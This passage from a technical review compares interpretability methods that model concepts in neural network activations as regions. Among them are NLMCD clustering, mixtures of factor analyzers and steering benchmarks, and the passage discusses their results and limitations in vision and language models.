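| Birds | 0.86 | 0.52 |

"Concept Activation Regions" concludes that its region score reflects the link between classes and concepts more faithfully than TCAV does. But the test favours the region score by design, because that score estimates how common a concept is in a class, while TCAV measures whether the class score responds to the concept. A network may ignore a trait that every bird of a species has. The region score uses no gradient, so it can show that a layer separates striped animals from plain ones but can't show that the classifier uses stripes.

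A flat boundary is enough for some concepts. Crabbé and van der Schaar studied a network that predicts deaths from prostate cancer, looking for the five grades doctors use to judge how likely the cancer is to spread. Their classifiers used a linear kernel and recognised the grades with 90 to 100 per cent accuracy.

### Finding dense regions without labels

Non-linear multi-dimensional concept discovery (NLMCD) looks for regions that nobody has named. Vielhaben and colleagues developed it in *Beyond Scalars* to compare vision transformers. They assume that each concept's activations lie on a surface with few dimensions, which may curve in any way. The method has four steps:

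1. It collects feature vectors from one layer. The study used about 316,000 vectors of 768 numbers each, one from each image in a quarter of ImageNet's training set.
2. UMAP reduces each vector to 50 numbers. It links every point to its nearest neighbours, here 30, and looks for an arrangement in fewer dimensions that keeps linked points close together.
3. HDBSCAN searches this arrangement for dense clusters. It counts two points as being at least as far apart as either of them is from its own 20th-nearest neighbour, so points in sparse areas move away from everything else. It then links the closest points first, which builds a tree of ever larger groups, and ignores groups of fewer than 50. Points that don't belong to any of the clusters it selects are noise.
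4. Every point receives a soft membership in each cluster, based on its distance from the cluster's densest points and on how dense the cluster is where the point would join it.

Suppose a point's relative memberships are 0.8 for "wheel" and 0.2 for "window", but the point would join the nearest cluster only at a quarter of that cluster's maximum density. Multiplying both memberships by a quarter gives final values of 0.2 and 0.05. The remaining 0.75 is the estimated probability that the point is noise.

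Unlike k-means and MCD, HDBSCAN chooses the number of clusters itself, but Vielhaben and colleagues still had to tune the settings. Letting UMAP pack points more tightly makes clusters denser but can create more noise, and using fewer neighbours preserves fine detail but distorts the overall layout. They chose the values that gave the best-separated clusters, but those clusters may not match anything the network uses.

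### Comparing two sets of concepts

Vielhaben and colleagues compare clusters from two layers by checking whether the same pairs of points belong together in both, because the layers have no shared coordinates in which to measure angles. If one layer groups four image patches as {a, b} and {c, d}, and another groups them as {a, b, c} and {d}, then a and b are together in both layers, and d is apart from a and from b in both. The groupings match on these three of the six pairs, so the alignment score is 3/6 = 0.5. For soft memberships, the score uses how much the similarity between each pair's memberships differs from one layer to the other, averaged over all pairs.

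The score is hard to interpret on its own, so comparisons between scores are more informative. Two random divisions of the data into 100 equal clusters would agree on about 98 per cent of pairs of points, because most pairs are in different clusters both times. Noise can also raise the score, because two points with almost no membership in any cluster have nearly identical memberships, and the formula treats them much like two points in the same concept.

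As a check, Vielhaben and colleagues assumed that each layer should be most similar to a layer next to it. They tested this on four transformers with the same architecture but different training, using image patches and also the special token that summarises the whole image. These are the shares of layers that passed, averaged over the four transformers:

| Method | Image patches | Summary token |
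|---|---|---|
| PCA | 0.74 | 0.58 |
| MCD | 0.81 | 0.20 |
| k-means | 0.90 | 0.73 |
| NLMCD | 0.95 | 0.90 |

NLMCD did best, but k-means came close on image patches even though it doesn't model curved shapes. For those patches, treating concepts as regions seems to matter more than allowing the regions to curve. The test also puts PCA at a disadvantage, because Vielhaben and colleagues set negative values to zero. The sign of a PCA direction is arbitrary, so this discards half of what each direction records.

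The transformers differed most in their late layers. Three were trained without class labels: CLIP on captioned images, and DINO and MAE on images alone. Their representations changed gradually, with a break around layer six. The fourth, trained to predict labels, changed abruptly between layers nine and ten, where its clusters began to match the ImageNet classes. By layer 11, the first three had placed related concepts, such as different dogs, near each other. The supervised model did this much less.

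Vielhaben and colleagues conclude that models trained with more supervision show less semantic organisation. Training on labels may push similar classes apart so that the model doesn't confuse them. But the study included only one fully supervised model, and UMAP's distance errors for that model rose sharply from layer eight onwards. The researchers accept that its late clusters are less trustworthy, so its late layers may be more semantically organised than UMAP shows.

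### The same method in language models

Specht, Krey and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Linear Concepts*, applied NLMCD to nine language models from the GPT-2, Llama, Qwen and Tulu families, using 100,000 tokens. Coverage is the share of tokens that HDBSCAN did not label as noise. Cluster quality compares density within and between clusters on a scale from −1 to 1:

| | Language models (median) | Vision models (typical) |
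|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 0.45 | about 0.2 |
| Cluster quality | 0.27 | about 0.5 |

More tokens belonged to a concept than in vision models, but the clusters were less clearly separated. Coverage fell from about 0.65 in early layers to 0.4 in late ones. UMAP's distance error also fell, from 10–12 to 3–4, so coverage was highest where UMAP distorted distances most. Some of this error may come from the arbitrary scale of UMAP's output.

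Specht and colleagues compared four methods on the neighbouring-layer test, and all four passed for at least 97 per cent of layers on average. But neighbouring layers stood out more with the alignment score, at 2.5 standard deviations above the average layer, compared with 1.9 for PCA and 1.3 for linear CKA, a common measure that compares whole layers without dividing them into concepts.

Specht and colleagues also used the clusters to study how models handle English and Mandarin. They measured how much concept membership English sentences shared with their Mandarin translations, then subtracted the amount shared by randomly paired sentences. The excess was 0.001 for GPT-2, 0.024 for Llama and 0.039 to 0.049 for the Qwen models. Sharing concepts across languages therefore seems to depend on training, though the effect is small even in Qwen.

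The comparison of training stages is harder to interpret. Tulu 3 starts from a Llama base model and adds supervised fine-tuning, then preference training, then reinforcement learning. The largest change came with supervised fine-tuning, and the last two stages had an alignment of 0.85 to 0.86 in most layers. In late layers of the vision transformers, two runs of NLMCD on the same activations had an alignment of only about 0.84. If clusters in language models vary as much between runs, 0.85 may be close to the highest score the method can give.

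### Regions with their own directions

NLMCD finds the shape of a concept but gives no coordinates within it. A mixture of factor analyzers (MFA) provides both. Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, model each activation as coming from one of K regions. If it comes from region k, then

x = μₖ + Wₖz + ε

Here μₖ is the centre of the region, the columns of Wₖ are a few local directions, z is the position along them, and ε is noise. A region is therefore a flat, blurred patch that can lie anywhere in the space, and several patches together can cover a curved surface.

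An MFA learns the centres and directions together, whereas MCD looks for directions only after clustering. The MFA is fitted to make the observed activations as probable as possible, so the directions affect which points belong to a region. Suppose region A is centred at (0, 0) with a standard deviation of 3 along the first axis and 0.5 along the second, and region B is centred at (4, 0) with a standard deviation of 0.5 along both. The point (2.5, 0) is closer to the centre of B, so k-means would assign it to B. If both regions are equally common, the MFA assigns it to A with a probability of 91 per cent, because A is more spread out along the first axis. Shafran and colleagues call this probability the region's responsibility for the point.

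The MFAs had 1,000 to 32,000 regions, with ten directions per region, and were trained on 100 million activations from Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. One region covered fiction and film genres. Moving an activation towards the region's centre made words such as "thriller", "horror" and "sitcom" more likely, while moving it along the region's local directions made words from narrower groups more likely, such as fantasy or detective stories.

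Broader concepts often spanned several regions. An AI judge compared 670 regions with their three nearest neighbours, and 61 per cent shared a theme with at least one of those neighbours. For example, happiness and surprise had separate regions within a larger area for emotions. An MFA can therefore split a concept into pieces, much as an SAE does, but the pieces lie next to each other, so they are easier to reassemble.

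### Localisation and steering

Shafran and colleagues tested whether the regions and directions capture information that the model uses. In the localisation tests, they replaced part of an activation with the corresponding part from another prompt and checked whether the answer changed as intended. For example, changing a city's continent should change only answers about its continent. All the methods used labels to select the relevant part, and DAS, a supervised method, also used them to learn it:

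| Model and information | SAE | MFA | DAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2: continent | 71.7 | 85.7 | 84.2 |
| Gemma-2: language | 58.9 | 64.0 | 69.7 |
| Gemma-2: country | 56.1 | 60.0 | 67.7 |
| Gemma-2: position of the right answer | 64.9 | 80.2 | 92.0 |
| Llama-3.1: continent | 70.6 | 81.6 | 81.1 |
| Llama-3.1: language | 56.8 | 67.3 | 69.1 |
| Llama-3.1: country | 57.6 | 62.8 | 64.1 |
| Llama-3.1: position of the right answer | 65.6 | 70.5 | 91.7 |

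The MFA beat the SAE in all eight cases. Some of its lead may come from the data, because Shafran and colleagues trained the MFA on the benchmark's own examples and took the SAE scores from earlier work. In a further test on Gemma-2, using only the MFA's centres hardly changed the scores for continent, language and country, but the score for the answer's position fell from 80 to 39. Geographical facts therefore correspond to regions, while the position of an answer requires the local directions.

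In the steering tests, Shafran and colleagues moved activations towards a region's centre and had a language model rate the resulting text for fluency and for how well it expressed the concept. The median score was about twice that of SAE directions in Gemma and a third higher in Llama, except in Llama's layer 8. Using more regions did not consistently improve the results, and asking for the concept in the prompt worked better than any unsupervised method.

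*MAxBench* (Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues, 2026) tested steering with concepts that have many members, such as animals and countries. The researchers drew random points from each method's representation of a concept, moved activations towards them, and rated the resulting text from 0 to 2. The score also rewarded variety, so a method that produced only dogs would do badly on "animals". In Gemma-3-1B, MFAs averaged 1.40 and SAEs 0.99. Affine subspaces, which are flat but need not pass through zero, scored 1.54 to 1.59. However, the researchers fitted these subspaces to examples of each concept, while the MFAs and SAEs had learned from general text.

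Most of the affine subspaces' advantage came from their centre. Random points around the average of the concept's examples, with no learned directions, scored 1.39, almost the same as the MFAs. Random points worked much less well in the other models, where the directions mattered too.

The days of the week provide a direct test of curvature, because Appapogu and colleagues could also draw a smooth curve through the average activations of the seven days:

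| Method | Gemma-3-27B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-3.5-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE | 1.31 | 1.40 | 0.54 |
| MFA | 1.51 | 0.32 | 1.55 |
| Best affine subspace | 1.84 | 1.81 | 1.72 |
| Curve through all seven days | 1.93 | 1.71 | 1.73 |
| Asking in the prompt | 1.87 | 1.86 | 1.80 |

The curve was better than the best affine subspace in Gemma, worse in Llama and about equal in Qwen. It also requires the days in their correct order, so it can't represent unordered concepts such as animals. So for steering, there is good evidence for letting a concept lie away from zero, but little evidence that it needs to be curved.

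### A mixture is not a sum

The main objection to MFAs is that they assign each activation to one region, while an activation may be the sum of several concepts. Suppose "wheel" has its centre at (2, 0) and "road" at (0, 2), and an image patch that shows both has the activation (2, 2). Responsibilities must add up to 1, so if they are equal and we ignore the local directions, we get 0.5 × (2, 0) + 0.5 × (0, 2) = (1, 1), which is half of the activation. The two values of 0.5 also mean that the model is unsure whether the patch shows a wheel or a road, not that the patch shows both.

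An MFA can avoid this problem by learning a separate region for "wheel on a road" at (2, 2). But ten objects that can each appear against ten backgrounds would then need 100 regions, even though there are only 20 concepts. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) proves a related result for methods that represent activations by reference points. If two concepts lie in orthogonal subspaces and always occur together, reference points that fit the combined activations lie at a distance from each concept on its own. In the example, the point (2, 2) is 2 units from "wheel" alone.

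MCD's clustering step and NLMCD, whose memberships add up to at most 1, have the same weakness. In one layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the MFA that Bhalla and colleagues trained explained about 55 per cent of the variance in the activations, while most SAEs explained about 85 per cent. We would expect this gap if activations are sums, though it doesn't prove that they are.

Shafran and colleagues also measured how much of each reconstruction came from parts that made sense in context, and found 96 per cent for MFAs and 29 per cent for SAEs. But an MFA reconstruction has only two main parts, a centre and a local offset, and may leave more of the activation unexplained.

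Fel and colleagues propose a partial remedy called additive decoding. It uses the subspaces the MFA learned but not the responsibilities. For each activation, it selects the few subspaces that fit best and solves for all their contributions together. In the synthetic test with four concepts per activation, this raised the MFA's recovery score (R²) from 0.38 to 0.88, so the local directions were useful even though the rule for combining them was wrong. Fel and colleagues call the remedy a heuristic because it contradicts the assumption under which the MFA learned its regions. A probabilistic model that allows several regions to be active at once would be more consistent, but they leave it to future work.

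### What the linear methods could do

MCD can divide a class score exactly among its concepts, but NLMCD can't. In NLMCD, a membership of 0.2 in "wheel" is the probability that an activation belongs to that concept. It doesn't measure how much of the activation comes from the concept, so we can't subtract the concept from the activation or calculate what it adds to the score. Crabbé and van der Schaar can divide the concept density among the pixels of an image, which explains why the image counts as striped but doesn't explain why the network classifies it as a zebra.

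Noise is a bigger problem for anyone looking for unexpected concepts. At the typical coverage for vision models, four out of five patches belong to no concept. Vielhaben and colleagues suggest that many of these patches would form clusters with more data, but HDBSCAN becomes too slow as the dataset grows. With 100,000 tokens and a minimum cluster size of 50, a concept that appears in fewer than one in 2,000 tokens can't form a cluster, however much it affects the model's output.
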